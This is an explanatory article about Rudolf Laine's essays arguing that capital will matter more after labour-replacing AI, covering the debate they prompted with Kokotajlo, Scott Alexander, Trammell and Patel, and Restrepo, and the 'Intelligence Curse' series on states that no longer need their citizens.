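# No Set Gauge: Rudolf Laine on economics and power after AGI

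## The blog and its argument about capital after AGI

*No Set Gauge* is a Substack newsletter in which Rudolf Laine writes about the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on civilisation. Reletter's directory entry for the newsletter lists 62 issues, all free to read. Laine also posts as L Rudolf L on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about the risks of AI takes place.

The blog's best-known essay, from December 2024, is titled *Capital, AGI, and human ambition* on Substack and *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* on LessWrong, where Laine posted it on 28 December. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. A longer series, *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), followed in April 2025. It discusses what governments and companies will do once their income no longer depends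 on people. The blog also includes a three-part scenario of the coming decades, an essay called *The Technology of Liberalism*, and four posts against handing human decisions over to AI.

Laine came to these subjects from alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. According to the biographies that he and Luke Drago publish beside their series, he studied computer science at Cambridge, suspended a doctorate in machine learning at Oxford and worked with researcher Owain Evans's group. He was lead author of the Situational Awareness Dataset, a test of how much a language model knows about itself and its circumstances, which OpenAI used to check models before release. He was then chief technology officer of Workshop Labs, with Drago as chief executive. The company tried to keep people economically useful by helping them pass their skills to private AIs they controlled.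 It has since joined the AI company Thinking Machines, where both men now work.

### Labour, capital and the assumption

Laine wrote the capital essay to dispute a claim he kept hearing, that money won't matter after AGI. He thought this was most likely wrong, and used two old terms from economics to explain why.

Laine uses "labour" to mean human mental and physical effort that produces something of value. Capital goods are things people have built and use in production, such as factories, data centres and software. "Capital" on its own covers both those goods and the money that can pay for them. This double meaning led many readers to take the word to mean savings, and Laine later added a note at the top of the essay to correct them.

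Machines have replaced labour for centuries, but each machine replaced only some of it. A loom could replace weavers but not accountants. In Laine's account, AI makes the replacement more general. A data centre running the right software can do an accountant's work, and a later version can do a lawyer's and an engineer's as well. He then assumes that AI comes to do the vast majority of paid tasks better, faster or cheaper than people do, leaving human work with almost no market value. He calls this labour-replacing AI. He does not try to prove that it will arrive, and the rest of the essay is conditional on it.

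People usually answer the worry about mass unemployment in one of two ways. The first is that governments will pay everyone a universal basic income (UBI), a regular sum without conditions. The second is that AI will soon become far more intelligent than people and, if it shares their aims, produce so much that nobody will need to think about money again. Laine grants the UBI for the sake of argument. He responds to the second answer by pointing out that prices carry information between parties who trade, so there will be prices as long as there are many parties, unless a single AI plans the whole economy. He adds that even a vast supply of goods is finite, so somebody has to decide who gets what.

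### Why money would buy more than it does now

Machines and buildings are easy to buy with money, but exceptional people are rather hard to hire with it. Usually only a good engineer can recognise a great one, so rich outsiders often choose wrongly or rely on credentials, and people with both talent and credentials are very scarce. The best people also tend to want something besides pay. A mathematician may love elegance, and a founder who believes in their own company would probably be a poor employee at someone else's.

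Laine's main illustration is a pair of American rocket companies. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, started Blue Origin in 2000, when he had $4.7 billion. Elon Musk's SpaceX followed in 2002. Laine writes that Blue Origin was much better funded for most of its history, and by the time of the essay it had 11,000 employees to SpaceX's 13,000. SpaceX still far outperformed it, which Laine attributes to an intense culture and outstanding staff. He also cites the Wright brothers, who had only a bicycle shop's resources but beat Samuel Langley's well-funded attempt to fly.

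One LessWrong commenter on *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* called the funding claim untrue, saying that SpaceX had never had less money than Blue Origin. The commenter allowed that Blue Origin's money perhaps came with fewer obligations, since it all came from Bezos, while SpaceX relied on investment, development contracts and income. Neither Laine nor the commenter gives financial accounts, and they may be counting different things, with Laine counting what Bezos could have spent and the commenter counting what each company actually had.

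Events in 2026 bear on the dispute a little. In May, Ars Technica's *Blue Origin may need external funding to hit ambitious launch targets* (2026) reported that the company was considering its first outside fundraising. Its chief executive, Dave Limp, had told staff that its planned launches would take more capital than a single investor could supply. By July, according to Fortune's *Bezos’ Blue Origin is raising outside capital for the first time* (2026), the fundraising was under way. These reports don't show who was richer in 2010, but Limp's statement that the company needs more capital makes it an awkward example of money failing for lack of talent. Laine's general point doesn't depend on this example, though. Venture capitalists pay enormous prices for a share in what a few people might do, and they would have little reason to if they could simply buy the same work.

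With labour-replacing AI they could. Laine concedes that judging which system is best may stay hard, even for specialists in testing AI. But a researcher who makes a visible breakthrough today sets off a bidding war because only one buyer can hire them, whereas an AI of the same quality can run in as many copies as buyers have chips for. Once someone has correctly judged its quality, every buyer can act on that judgement, and competition among the copies drives the price down. The AI also doesn't insist on work it finds worthwhile, at least within the limits of its safety training. Laine imagines an AI with a genius for mathematics being used to prove that mundane software is correct.

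Cheap genius would therefore not put buyers on an equal footing. If every buyer can hire the same genius, finding one is no longer an advantage, and buyers differ mainly in how many copies they can afford to run, which depends on how much money they started with.

### Why governments would need people less

Rich people getting more for their money would matter less if everyone else kept some leverage over them, which for most people comes from their work. A UBI would replace their wages, but it is unclear why anyone in power would keep paying it. Laine therefore asks why governments treat their citizens well.

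Laine finds several causes for the improvement of the past few centuries. After the Enlightenment, moral ideas gave more weight to liberty and the individual. Countries also grew rich enough to help their poor. A serious effort to do so would have bankrupted a pre-industrial state, and effective medicine did not yet exist. AI should add to the wealth, but its effect on moral ideas is hard to predict. Laine spends most of his time on a less flattering cause, the self-interest of states, because he thinks people underrate it.

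Since the industrial revolution, a state that wanted to keep up with its rivals has needed skilled workers, and therefore schools, as well as a middle class with money to spend. It has done better by taking talent from any class and leaving people free enough to do science and start companies. Laine notes that even the Chinese Communist Party wants educated and prosperous citizens and has some reason to allow them certain freedoms. Feudal rulers, by contrast, did best by keeping a small upper class over illiterate peasants, taking as much from the peasants as they could give without dying, and spending a good part of it on wars with the neighbours.

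Labour-replacing AI would end the industrial arrangement without bringing back the feudal one, because machines would produce what rulers once took from peasants. People would no longer matter to competition between states, so a government that spent less on them and more on its AI would gain on one that did the reverse.

They would also lose their means of objecting. Governments fear a strike in an important industry because production stops, and they fear a restless army because soldiers can refuse orders or stage a coup. Citizens can also offer to make the country stronger in ten years if the government invests in them. Neither the threat nor the offer would work once AI ran both the economy and the army. Adam Smith wrote that he owed his dinner to the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker, not to their benevolence. In Laine's future, most people could rely only on the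 benevolence of the state or of the owners of AI. He adds that the same reasoning would apply to companies if they became the strongest institutions.

Democracy is the best counterweight, because it gives every person a formal share of power whatever their work is worth. But by Laine's figures, only about 13% of people live in liberal democracies, and 27% live in closed autocracies. Humane states would also have to compete with less scrupulous ones, and over a long enough time that competition could push spending on human welfare towards zero.

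The argument depends heavily on this step, which has the least measurement behind it. Laine does not estimate how much morals, wealth and self-interest each contribute to decent government, and their relative importance matters. Rich democracies already spend heavily on people who will never work again. If this spending comes from conviction, it might continue even when nobody is economically useful, but it might not if it depends on pensioners' votes and the bargaining power of the people who pay for pensions. Laine concludes that people should build benevolence into their institutions while they still have the leverage to insist on it.

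### The routes from the bottom to the top

Even a generous and stable state could lack upward mobility. Laine puts great value on what he calls outlier success, when someone starts with little money or power and gains great influence through their own work. People at the top rarely push for large changes because the present order suits them, so he reasons that much of the pressure for change would disappear if others could no longer rise. He therefore goes through the known routes to outlier success.

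Entrepreneurship looks healthy for now. AI tools let a small team do what used to take a large one, and they help people enter fields they never trained for. In one narrow scenario, AI remains a tool and founders keep succeeding because they supply the direction. Laine thinks it more likely that strong AI makes founders unnecessary too. An investment fund could use its money to create hundreds of AI-run start-ups without involving any founders.

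Laine expects human achievement in the hard sciences to last only a few more years, because AI improves fastest where there is a clear test of whether an answer is right. Intellectuals are a less clear case. Keynes, Friedman and Hayek all did technical economics, but their influence came from the worldviews they promoted. Paul Samuelson, who dominated the mathematical side, had less influence. Developing a worldview takes moral judgement as well as correctness, and it's uncertain how people would receive one from a machine. Laine's guess is still pessimistic. Great ideologies have been powerful partly because genius is rare, and if AI produces many brilliant ones, no single ideology may stand out, least of all a human one.

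Politics probably changes least, because most voters will want a human in office and politicians write the rules about who may do the job. Cheaper campaigning could help newcomers, unless the best AI is so expensive that it helps those with the most money. Laine slyly advises people with political skill to take it somewhere it is less common than in government, as he thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI did, and wait for AI employees to make expertise matter less and office politics more.

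Outsiders have had no direct path to great power through war since Napoleon, because a modern army needs an industrial base that only established states have. AI might reopen the path through a coup, though Laine sees ways it could make a coup either easier or harder. A plotter would need fewer people to go along, since machines would do the fighting, but whoever controls the machines can write the chain of command into their code, which binds more tightly than custom does. A commander with cheap drones and new tactics might also beat an existing army. Laine would not welcome any of these upsets. He treats religion briefly, as a mixture of cases already covered, since rising within an old faith resembles politics and founding a new one resembles being an intellectual.

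Laine concludes that strong enough AI harms every route, though perhaps politics the least. His forecast about science is better supported than those about ideas and politics because it rests on a specific feature of how AI learns. The other two are guesses about what human audiences will accept, and he words them as guesses.

### Why nobody would level the field

A society could still give people a new start by deliberately redistributing wealth. Laine doubts that it would, citing *The Great Leveler*, Walter Scheidel's history of inequality. Scheidel concluded that large reductions in inequality have come from total war, violent revolution, state collapse, or plague, and almost never from deliberate political choice in peacetime.

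Laine then imagines the politics of a time when a UBI has passed and nobody is starving. Countries and companies are racing to put AI to use. This takes vast investment, so everyone is courting the owners of capital, and the top AI companies are as powerful as states. He thinks redistribution is unlikely to top the political agenda unless a new movement spreads very fast, perhaps because people without jobs can give all their time to politics or because AI gives them a new way to organise.

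Scheidel's history may be even less comforting than Laine suggests. Plague levelled incomes largely because it killed workers, and the survivors could then demand higher wages. A plague would not raise wages if labour had no market value.

The outlook is worse between countries. Some states will gain far more from AI than others, and a UBI is hard to extend to foreigners under politics like today's. Rich countries admit immigrants mainly because they do useful work, so they would admit fewer once AI can do that work. Laine foresees something like a global caste system based on country of birth.

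### Comfort without movement

If all this holds, whoever has substantial capital when labour-replacing AI arrives keeps the advantage permanently. Laine sketches three versions of the result in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. The best is a much richer, more unequal and entirely static Norway, with AI in place of oil. Everyone shares in the income and lives well, but people's ambitions shrink to status among their friends. People would owe their importance to something that happened before AGI, such as an uncle having worked on the technical staff at OpenAI, much as a feudal family owed its rank to an ancestor's battle. In a worse version, the owners of AI become unchecked trillionaires, and a permanent aristocracy forms whose ranks reflect who owned what when AGI arrived. The underclass might even accept this, since most feudal peasants accepted their lot without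 a superhumanly persuasive AI influencing them. In the worst version, humanity dies out, possibly over a long period, as competition keeps favouring the power of AI over human welfare.

Poverty is missing from the first of these, and Laine explains why with a calculation. Suppose that only the United States grows rich from AI, that its government gives foreigners nothing, and that American billionaires give away 1% of their wealth. Giving $500,000 to each of 8 billion people would cost $4 quadrillion, so the billionaires would need $400 quadrillion in total. Laine says this requires growth of roughly 70,000-fold, which implies a starting figure of about $5.7 trillion. That is slightly more than 16 doublings, which would multiply the starting figure by 65,536.

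How long that takes depends mainly on the pace of growth. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles about every 23 years and would need about 375 years. One that doubled every six months, the kind of explosive growth Laine has in mind, would need eight. The size of the gift matters much less. If the billionaires gave 10%, about 13 doublings would be enough, and if they gave 0.1%, it would take between 19 and 20. If they gave nothing, no amount of growth would be enough. Laine warns that with slower growth, or a transition that strips much of the world's population of power, even material comfort could be in doubt.

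By the same arithmetic, fortunes that grow at the same rate stay in the same proportion. Scott Alexander restates the argument this way in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, his reply to the essay in Astral Codex Ten. He argues that everyone will have about equally good AI investment advisers, so everyone's capital will grow at the same rate. If one person starts with $10,000 and another with $10 million, after 16 doublings they have about $655 million and $655 billion. Neither will ever lack anything, but the second is still a thousand times richer, and the first no longer has any work to sell that might close the gap.

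This is why Laine fears a static society more than poverty. Growth can end poverty even if the rich are stingy, but no amount of growth changes people's relative positions if everyone's wealth grows only in proportion to what they already have. Part of his objection is a feeling that a society with a fixed ruling caste isn't alive. His more practical objection is that rulers who can't be replaced and don't need anyone's work have less reason to notice or correct a slow disaster that harms everyone else.

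Laine admits that his argument raises the stakes of personal finance over the next two to ten years, but he doesn't want readers to respond by just piling up money. He says he will be sad if anyone reads the essay and takes a job in quantitative finance, and slightly sad if someone drops an ambitious project on AI for a safe, well-paid post at Anthropic. The argument also makes the present unusually valuable for people whose main asset is their effort, because effort can still change how things turn out. He borrows the economist Robin Hanson's name for our age, "the dreamtime", when the future order and its values are not yet fixed. Earlier upheavals such as industrialisation and the internet were good for ambitious people, and this one could be both the best for them and the last.

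Laine is less definite about what ambitious people should aim for. He complains that people around LessWrong tend to treat the future as a problem to solve once, by working out the right morality and the right AI and then applying the answer everywhere. He admits that this is a caricature of their leading thinkers. He would rather keep a society that individuals can go on changing, but says he doesn't know how to secure one. He expects AI to overtake people unevenly, leaving areas where human effort still matters, at least for a while. In the long run, he thinks people will have to augment themselves to keep up.

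## Objections to the capital argument, and Laine's replies

Laine's essay drew a long discussion on LessWrong. Much of it was about whether people should save money for the time after AGI, a question he had hardly meant to raise.

### Saving for AGI

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, objected to the way *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* opens. He wrote that when people like him say money won't matter after AGI, they mean that saving now to spend later is a bad plan, not that money will disappear.

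Kokotajlo worried that savings might not survive the transition to AGI. People could lose control of the AIs or fight a war over them. Whoever controls the AIs could also redistribute wealth, perhaps to people favoured by the leaders of the AGI project. Even if savings survived, he thought they would do their owner less good. He guessed that a planet might then cost what a house costs now.

A commenter took this as a reason to save, since a planet must be more useful than a house. Kokotajlo replied that someone who saves half their income today lives in a cheap apartment instead of a nice house, and notices the difference every day. If they had half as much money in the future, he argued, they would own half a planet instead of a whole one, and there would be little that they couldn't do as a result.

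That holds for wants that are soon satisfied, such as comfort, but some wants grow with the resources available. One commenter replied that a whole planet's energy might keep them alive twice as long, and Kokotajlo conceded that it would then be worth almost twice as much to anyone who valued extra years equally. Another commenter expected people to turn planets into computers and connect them to their own minds.

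One participant replied with a middle case, in which every doubling of spending adds the same satisfaction. If satisfaction is the natural logarithm of daily spending in dollars, it is zero at $1 a day, about 7 at $1,000, and 69 at a galaxy owner's $10³⁰. Doubling any budget adds 0.69, so the galaxy owner has as much reason to want more as a well-off person has today. Another participant thought most people's satisfaction levels off faster than this.

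The comparison changes for people who want money for charitable or political ends. Kokotajlo pointed out that someone spending to influence AGI now competes with only billions of dollars, whereas someone who waits until afterwards would compete with perhaps a hundred trillion. A commenter made a rough estimate of the difference. $1 million is two billionths of the world's wealth of about $500 trillion, though it might buy ten times that share of influence over the far future because so few people spend on it. If another $10 billion for AI safety cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point, $1 million would cut it by one part in a million. The commenter estimated that giving now would be about 100 times as effective, but thought other reasonable inputs could reverse the answer.

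Laine agreed with nearly all of Kokotajlo's case. He admitted that opening with the claim about money had probably been misleading, and said that a bystander would do better to build social connections than savings, because connections would help in more kinds of future. The two differed little on power. Laine had thought that AI armies might make coups easier or harder. Kokotajlo thought they would make coups easier, and expected things to go well for most people only if regulation ended the race to AGI or the winner chose to give power away.

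About a year later, Laine reviewed his own essay for LessWrong's annual look back at older posts. He wrote that readers had mostly discussed saving and inequality between people, while he had been writing about power, ambition and dynamism. He also made a new argument, that the longer a set of social rules lasts, the better people get at gaming its quirks. In the past, a society where this went too far collapsed, and invaders brought new rules. An economy run by AI might never collapse, so its culture could go on decaying indefinitely. Laine offered this argument tentatively and admitted that he had no general theory of why dynamism matters so much to him.

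### Whether the rich would stay rich

In January 2025, Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten to the claim that inequality would be permanent. He reconstructs the argument as assuming equal returns, but Laine's essay never claims that returns will be equal. Its argument requires only that people without capital can't catch up.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay from the end of 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discuss Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn more on their savings. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, when capital needed workers. Extra hammers are of little use without extra people to swing them, so as the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. They argue that once machines can work without people, new machines will stay useful however many there are,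 and inequality will grow without this correction.

Trammell and Patel measure inequality by the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. They suggest income inequality might settle at around 0.95 if nearly all income came from capital and everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same rate of return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

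They don't expect it to settle, partly because fast-growing companies increasingly stay private, so small investors can't buy in. Small differences in return compound. If two equal fortunes earn 10% and 8% a year, after 50 years the first has grown about 117-fold and the second 47-fold, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. After a century the ratio is over 6 to 1.

This future is more unequal than Alexander's version but less static, because patient owners would overtake richer ones who spent more. Alexander also imagines returns of 1,000-fold a year just after AGI. Someone who invested half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million a year later, while a friend who spent it all would still be living on $50,000. The widest gap might eventually be between people who lived through the transition and people born after it.

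Alexander gives eight reasons to doubt that inequality would last, and the one he calls "pretty likely" is taxation. If several AI companies held each other in check, none could overthrow the government, which might also have powerful AIs of its own, and elections would continue. Voters who tolerate great fortunes now for the sake of growth might be less tolerant of immortal plutocrats who do no work. A tax that kept the return on wealth below the economy's growth rate would eventually shrink the fortunes relative to the economy.

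Trammell and Patel agree that redistribution should get easier in one respect, because a democracy would no longer need to reward hard work. But capital can move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, then one raises its tax and all new investment goes to the other. At a return of 5% a year, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after roughly a decade. At 100%, this takes less than a year. They conclude that a lasting tax would need international agreement, and that a country that stayed out of it might soon outgrow all the others combined.

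Alexander's tax needs no new institution, but it does need elections to keep their power, and Laine doubts that they would once the state no longer needed people's work. Trammell and Patel suggest that citizens might keep some power through their ability to cause destruction, since AI could let many more people make biological weapons. A reader objected in a comment on their essay that such weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state run on machines, and that a state would want fewer people at large who could use them. The threat would therefore give rulers more reason to disarm citizens than to listen to them.

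Laine has called Alexander's essay valuable for showing how many outcomes are possible, and says he has long meant to answer it. His comments on LessWrong suggest how he might reply. When another commenter predicted that existing governments would at first keep control of most resources, Laine replied that he cared less about which institution ruled than about whether it needed people. He thinks history shows that people do well when their welfare adds to someone's power. In his view, if several powers compete through AI, each is under pressure to spend everything on AI and nothing on people.

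Laine allowed that they might cooperate instead, citing Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities share a resource without ruining it. He also allowed that a tiny part of such a rich economy might be enough for everyone. A commenter answered that Ostrom's communities work because their members have to keep dealing with one another, and that AI would make this less necessary.

### Google and the upstarts

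One commenter thought Laine had never shown why rich companies would start to beat upstarts. The commenter pointed to Google, which invented the transformer (the design behind today's language models), owns DeepMind, makes its own chips and has a lot of cash, yet trailed OpenAI and Anthropic at the time. Another participant answered that Google's models were already competitive, and that OpenAI, worth about $150 billion and backed by Microsoft, was not a poor upstart.

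Laine replied that the handicaps of big companies come largely from employing people. Big companies struggle to hire and promote the right people, and they lose information as they grow. AI staff would ease both problems. He imagined a world in which software engineering costs almost nothing. Anyone could start a software company, but Google could watch the web for any new product that made money, copy it at once and offer the copy to its existing customers. Today this would take too much of its engineers' time. If Google were still too slow, some other rich company would do it.

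Laine's reply is persuasive about products that are easy to copy once someone has made them. It is less persuasive about the Google example, because the commenter blamed bad strategy, and Google could afford to do whatever its rivals were doing. Laine has to assume that AI will supply good judgement about what to build as well as the labour to build it. He granted that there might be a flaw somewhere, and that for a while AI would leave gaps for people to exploit.

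Another commenter predicted that "capital" would become a useless category. Once labour was cheap, they expected value to move to whatever was still scarce, such as chip factories, electricity and rare earth minerals, and the important divisions to be between owners of different things. Laine replied that chip factories and power stations are capital. The commenter answered that ice cream trucks are capital too, but owning one doesn't give anyone much power.

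A third reader made the same point with four investments of equal value today: a savings account, a nuclear power company, a maker of nuts and bolts, and a recruitment firm. The reader thought that the power company would prosper because AIs need electricity, and that the recruitment firm was "toast". Laine replied that a recruiter could switch to supplying people who help improve AI, as one successful firm already had. *Keeping capital is the challenge*, a LessWrong post, accepts that capital will matter more, but warns that today's investments will hold their value only if investors can still get reliable information.

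These objections make it harder to predict who would be on top, but they give little reason to think that people with nothing to invest could improve their position. They therefore challenge Laine's picture of a fixed aristocracy more than his claim that people could no longer rise through work.

The critic of "capital" also argued that some powerful companies would defend ordinary people's incomes, because Walmart, Amazon, Apple and companies that depend on advertising all need customers with money to spend. Laine agreed that this was important, but he was thinking about what happens if AI's buying power overtakes that of humans and the economy shifts to serving AI. The two also agreed that AI helps equality at first. For example, a person using Claude might match the output of a traditional legal team, so a rich opponent could no longer win just by overwhelming them with paperwork.

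### The value of human work

Some critics reject Laine's starting assumption that human work will have almost no market value. Machines have taken over most of the tasks that people did in 1800, yet wages still make up more than half of all income, much as they did then. When a machine makes one product cheaper, people spend the savings on other products, some of which need workers.

The critics also appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than any typist still hires one, because typing would take time away from surgery. The same would apply to AIs as long as computing power was limited, since using it for one task would leave less for others. Comparative advantage guarantees that people will have something useful to do, but not that they can live on the pay, especially if the resources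 that keep a worker alive could run an AI that produces more.

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models what might happen to wages. He assumes that AI can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, and gives energy production as a likely example. Work is accessory if it can stay fixed while everything else grows, as fine dining perhaps can. Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, but people may keep some accessory work because automating it would waste computing power.

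From then on, a worker is worth the computing power that their work saves. If an extra unit of computing power adds *A* to output, and a machine needs *α* units to do the worker's job, the wage is *A* × *α*, or somewhat less in accessory work that isn't automated. In the long run neither number grows, so wages stop rising. Output keeps growing with the supply of computing power, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

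Restrepo's figures give an idea of how far it could fall. He puts the human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and the eventual capacity of all computers at up to 10⁵⁴. At the higher brain figure, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10²⁷ operations a second, less than one part in 10²⁶ of that maximum capacity.

Even so, total wages in the model end up no lower than before AGI. Restrepo imagines sending 1% of workers to a zone without AI, where they would produce as much as they used to. In an efficient market this move can't raise total output, so the same workers must produce at least as much where AI is in use. The proof fails if people need some finite resource that AI also uses, which is when a worker's pay might not cover their food. The proof also covers only total wages, so some people could still lose a great deal.

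Restrepo finds that work keeps a value Laine assumed it would lose, but his result supports much of Laine's conclusion. Laine's argument about power depends on how badly the economy needs workers, and Restrepo writes that nobody would notice if half the population stopped working.

The evidence so far is much more modest. Neither trouble in a few occupations nor growth in others would settle the matter, because in Restrepo's model some occupations can suddenly lose pay during the transition while others do well until AI reaches them. Labour's share of income is a more direct test. Trammell and Patel note that capital's share has risen to as much as 44% in American business outside farming, compared with a historical range of 20% to 40% in rich countries, although the share for the whole American economy is lower and has changed less.

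### The "permanent underclass"

In Silicon Valley, the worry about capital became the slogan that people had only a few years left to escape the "permanent underclass", those without capital who could never rise after AGI. Alexander attacked the slogan in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (January 2026). He cites the New Yorker for an account of the phrase, and lists Laine's work and Trammell and Patel's essay among the articles that inspired it.

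Alexander thinks the slogan mainly frightens people who are already well off. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pledged 10% of his wealth to charity, so Alexander jokes that the worst they face is owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. He would rather they used the last years of human influence to do something worth remembering. His example is Saint Veronica, whom people still honour for handing Jesus a cloth, while nobody remembers the richest olive merchant in Jerusalem that year.

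Alexander later decided he had got the tone wrong, and set out his reasoning plainly in *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grows 100-fold, $25,000 in the stock market becomes $2.5 million. People with no savings could then live as well as they do now if 1% of wealth were redistributed, or 0.0001% if growth were million-fold. The United States already redistributes about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government. Alexander concedes that people who lose their jobs early could run out of money before the growth arrives. He also takes the danger of coups and oligarchy seriously, but doesn't think a few million more dollars would protect anyone from them.

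A LessWrong reviewer who had read Alexander's first essay still sided with Laine. Alexander's case relies on the very rich remaining generous to distant strangers. The reviewer thinks this generosity depends on cultural forces that are hard to predict, and that far more capable AI would greatly change the culture. Alexander's percentages are reassuringly small, but their size doesn't establish that anyone will keep paying them.

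Laine and Alexander give similar practical advice. In his self-review, Laine quoted Alexander's plea not to waste the years before AGI on escaping the underclass, and wished he had stressed the point more. He also told Kokotajlo that he wouldn't cancel a utopia because some people could buy 30 planets and others only a continent. He still worried that its people might no longer matter and that its culture might stagnate.

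If charity is unreliable, citizens might want something harder to take away. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) compare the main proposals by how much control over capital each would give people. They think it may be too fatalistic to expect support to end once work loses its value, since rich countries already pay for many people who can't work. But they understand why people would want a stronger guarantee.

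A UBI gives people less control than the other public schemes, because citizens can only vote for politicians who tax and regulate companies. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares and passes on the dividends, which keep coming even if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives citizens the shares directly. People could also buy shares with a UBI, but Trammell and Ho suspect that many would buy too few because they are used to a world in which they can live by working.

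Their most extreme proposal is for each citizen to own some valuable equipment and be able to shut it down or even destroy it. They admit that this may sound cartoonish and would be very risky if done badly, but it would give people back something like the power to strike.

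## The intelligence curse and the case for keeping humans in charge

Trammell and Ho's most extreme proposal would preserve people's leverage by letting citizens stop machines that the economy needs. In 2025, Luke Drago and Laine had proposed preserving it by building AI that keeps people useful.

Drago started this work in January 2025, days after Laine published the capital essay. He thought what Laine had described needed a name and more evidence, and he called it the intelligence curse. In April the two men published a seven-chapter series under that name, jointly credited for all of it. Most of the series was new, but Laine's essay, heavily reworked, became the third chapter and Drago's became the fourth. The second chapter grew out of a story in Drago's essay about a company that replaces its analysts.

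### How the curse would work

The series begins with companies. A large office firm is shaped like a pyramid, with many juniors at the bottom and a few executives at the top. Drago and Laine expect AI to replace its staff from the bottom up, which they call pyramid replacement. Laptops made analysts more productive but were useless without them. Drago and Laine instead imagine an AI system in 2030 that does any junior employee's task itself, 20% faster and 10% better, for $10,000 a year, which is at least 80% less than the employee costs.

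Most firms would cut staff gradually. They would hire fewer graduates at first, and later none. Layoffs would follow, perhaps when a recession gave managers a reason, and would reach the managers too as AI learned to handle longer tasks. Eventually only the top executives would remain, and some boards might replace even them. The pair admit this last stage is speculative. They also expect regulation, unions and the importance of personal relationships to slow the process in some industries.

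A state that taxes wages earns more when its citizens become more productive. After AGI, it would mostly tax the companies that make or use AI. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. *The Intelligence Curse* treats a shift towards an oil state's revenue pattern as the sign that the curse is taking hold.

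Spending on people would then stop paying for itself. A school is partly an investment, because its pupils will later pay more tax. If machines can do everything the pupils might learn to do, the state gets nothing back. Parents may still want a human teacher, but the state would have no financial reason to pay for one. Companies would also have no reason to offer high salaries, or the free meals and laundry that Silicon Valley firms use to compete for engineers.

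People would also lose the power to bargain for what they no longer received. Strikes would be useless, as Laine argued in the capital essay, and people without wages would have little influence as customers. Cafes would close, while landlords and energy companies would prosper by selling to AI firms, governments and the very rich.

### The evidence from oil and minerals

The name adapts the resource curse, in which some states rich in oil or minerals serve their citizens worse than states that depend on taxing their citizens. Political scientists call a state that lives on such resource income a rentier state. One of the series' examples is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has untapped minerals worth more than $24 trillion. About 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Congo also has a long history of war and authoritarian rule, so its poverty is weak evidence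 of the effect of minerals alone.

The series takes a better comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both very poor in the 1970s, when a long-ruling autocrat took power in each. Between 1995 and 2014, both received slightly over $8,000 a person in resource income. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, while a small circle around the president kept the wealth.

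Similar incomes therefore led to very different treatment. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers provide welfare when they fear for their survival, and that the threat of revolt explains the welfare states of most Gulf monarchies. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would help citizens after AGI. A ruler who had bought off a revolt could later return to repression, AI surveillance could detect almost any plot, and cheap drones might make an armed uprising hopeless.

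Norway escaped the resource curse through good government. It had a stable democracy and a competent civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 a person. Masi and Ricciuti, whose 2019 work the series cites, found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic avoided the harm. Steinar Holden, an economist who advised Norway's finance ministry, is unsure how far other countries could copy Norway's approach.

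Norway also makes the proposed warning sign less useful. It gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and Congo gets about a third from mining. If such different governments can depend on resources to nearly the same degree, citizens can't use the revenue share to predict which kind they will get.

A LessWrong reader rejected the standard story of the resource curse, arguing that Norway and Congo differ in too many other ways. The authors replied with historical research, including a study of 19th-century Peru. Peru earned so much from guano, the bird droppings it sold as fertiliser, that it abolished other taxes and put off modernising its finances, while borrowing heavily. This is better evidence for the mechanism than a comparison of two countries, because it shows how one state changed as its need for taxpayers fell.

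Peru had no modern welfare state to dismantle, though. Another reader pointed out that many failed rentier states were poor before they found their resource, and that not building schools is easier than closing them. Today's rich democracies would be more like Norway when AGI arrives. But Norway still needed workers, soldiers and officials after it found oil, and no country has yet tested whether good institutions survive when the state needs hardly anyone.

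### Incentives and institutions

Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can resist incentives, but they think incentives usually prevail in the long run. *The Intelligence Curse* draws on the historian Ian Morris, who argues that farming pushed nearly every society towards hierarchy and that industry later rewarded freer, better educated ones. The series also cites *Anarchy as Architect*, in which MacInnes and colleagues trace similar changes to ancient weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, and they dominated everyone else. Iron could equip whole armies, and inequality fell as power spread.

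MacInnes and colleagues also describe a model in which each possible society has a level of welfare and a level of competitiveness. Rivals eliminate any society that isn't competitive enough. A new technology that makes a happier society possible can still leave people worse off if it also makes possible a harsher society that outcompetes the happier one. Drago and Laine fear that AI will be such a technology.

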